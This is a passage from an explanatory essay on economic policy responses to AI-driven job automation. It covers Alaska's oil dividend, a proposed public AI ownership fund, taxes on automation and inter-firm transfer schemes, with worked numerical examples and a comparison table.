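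Alaska created its Permanent Fund in 1976 to invest part of its oil revenue, and since 1982 has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of similar states and found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the share working part-time. Some people probably chose to work less, while others found jobs because Alaskans were spending more. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated that the dividend keeps 15,000 to 25,000 people out of poverty in a typical year, or about 2% to 3% of the population.

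Lorenz Kueng found that households spent only about a quarter of the dividend on everyday goods and services within three months. Richer households spent a larger share than poorer ones, perhaps because the sum was too small for them to bother planning around. People would probably spend more of a dividend that replaced a lost salary, since they would need it for rent and food.

Such a dividend would require an enormous fund. Paying 340 million Americans $10,000 each would cost $3.4 trillion a year. To cover that, a fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would have to be worth $85 trillion, almost three times what the country produces in a year. A government could start smaller and let the fund grow with AI profits, but the dividend would then come too late to help the first people who lose their jobs.

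Imas prefers a public fund to a tax on AI companies because he thinks it would keep up demand without discouraging innovation. He would not let people sell their stakes, because some would sell in an emergency or fall for a scam and be left with neither wages nor capital. He also thinks the fund would remedy both dangers he describes, because it would give households money to spend and the economy a stock of savings.

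But Imas does not say how the government would get the shares. Alaska had oil under public land, whereas a government that buys shares in AI companies has to tax or borrow, and one that requires companies to hand over shares is taxing their owners. A fund can still be better than a yearly profits tax, because its income does not depend on a new vote each year. However, politicians can cut the payments, as Alaska's governor did in 2016, when he reduced the dividend by about half to help close a budget deficit.

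Several proposals from 2026 combine taxes with ownership. South Korea's prime minister has suggested linking a basic income to a tax on AI wealth, according to Windfall Trust. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* proposes "social automation funds" and accounts that trace income to the workers or machines that produced it.

The share of profits that would have to be redistributed is large but not absurd. In the earlier example, based on the extreme scenario from Anthropic's institute, owners receive 72 of an output of 132. Moving about 19 of that 72, a little over a quarter, to people who spend like workers would return consumption to its old share of output.

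*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) also finds that ownership affects whether automation raises consumption. In the pessimistic case, consumption ends up lower than without automation because a few people own most of the gains, workers lose skills, and about 18% of existing capital becomes obsolete each year instead of 6%. With broader ownership, faster productivity growth and less obsolescence, consumption ends up higher. Because several assumptions change at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from ownership. Changing only the assumption about skills, so that automation helps people move into better jobs, also raises consumption substantially.

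### Whether only an automation tax would work

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that basic income, taxes on profits and worker shareholding would all fail to stop firms from automating too much, and that only a tax on automation would succeed. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker bears only its own share of the lost sales. With *N* firms and a loss of ℓ per task, a tax of

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)

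charges the firm for the part that falls on its rivals.

Suppose there are seven firms, the wage is $1, AI saves 70 cents per task, and each replacement costs the industry 35 cents of sales. The tax is then 30 cents. If integration costs rise as in the earlier example, with *k* equal to $1, the model gives these results:

| Policy | Tasks that firms automate | Best rate for the firms jointly | Excess, in percentage points |
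|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income or profits tax | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Workers receive 20% of profits | 64.5% | 35% | 29.5 |
| Displaced workers recover 60% of their pay instead of 30% | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Displaced workers recover all their pay | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Tax of 30 cents per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

Basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates, so it doesn't affect the decision to automate. A profits tax reduces the gain from automating but never makes it negative. If automating a task adds 10 cents to profit, a 20% tax leaves 8 cents, and the firm still automates. Profit sharing has a small effect because workers spend some of their extra income at the firm, but most of the sales lost to automation are still lost by rivals.

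The table also shows that the claim about the tax is too strong, because replacing all of the lost pay closes the gap as well. Replacing pay keeps the extra automation from reducing sales, whereas the tax makes firms automate less. But with 70% of tasks automated, replacing the pay costs 49 cents per task, twice the 24.5 cents that firms gain, so taxpayers outside the industry would have to cover much of the bill.

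A law that required firms to pay displaced workers severance would do some of both. In this example, about 32 cents per task would also bring automation down to 35%, and the money would go straight to the people who lost their jobs. (Once firms had to pay it, they would jointly prefer to automate even less, so by the standard in the table some excess would remain.)

The best tax rate in the table is the one that maximizes the firms' combined profits, and that standard is the most questionable part of the ranking. Output is fixed in the basic model, so the firms' lost revenue is their customers' gain, and a tax that protects profits has something in common with the price-raising codes of 1933. Counting workers' lost wages would favor less automation than the table suggests, while counting customers' lower prices would favor more. Weighing these effects in the model requires a judgment about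 whose losses count.

The right tax is smaller if displaced workers find good jobs or owners spend more of their profits on the industry's products, and it becomes a subsidy if the workers end up better paid than before. A government would have to estimate these effects and find out which tasks each firm had automated. Firms could also move the work abroad, so the tax might need to cover imports. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a rough tax could still help, because the first small reduction in excess automation brings the largest gain.

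In this model, Imas's fund would work much like a basic income and leave firms' decisions unchanged. That limitation matters much less in his own example of a collapse in demand, because moving income to people who spend it brings idle machines back into use. An automation tax would slow the loss of wages, but it would help people already out of work only if the government gave them the revenue.

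Banerjee and Wang propose that firms that have automated pay firms that have kept their teams, at no cost to taxpayers. Suppose 60 of 100 firms still have their teams, and the government wants to make keeping a team worth $10,000 more than before. Each of the 40 automated firms pays $6,000 and each of the other 60 receives $4,000, so the amounts paid and received both total $240,000. California and China already use a similar system for cars, in which makers that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more.

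In the earlier example of a town where every firm had automated, a firm that rebuilt its team alone lost $4,000. If rebuilding itself cost nothing, a reward just over that amount would persuade the first firms to do it. As more followed, local sales would recover, and once two-thirds of firms had teams again, the rest would want to rebuild without a reward. The policy could therefore be temporary, whereas the tax in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model has to last as long as displaced workers remain worse off.

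If AI improved so much that firms in the town would automate regardless of what their neighbors did, only permanent support would preserve the jobs. Banerjee and Wang also find that letting automation continue can be better if rebuilding is costly and few teams are left.
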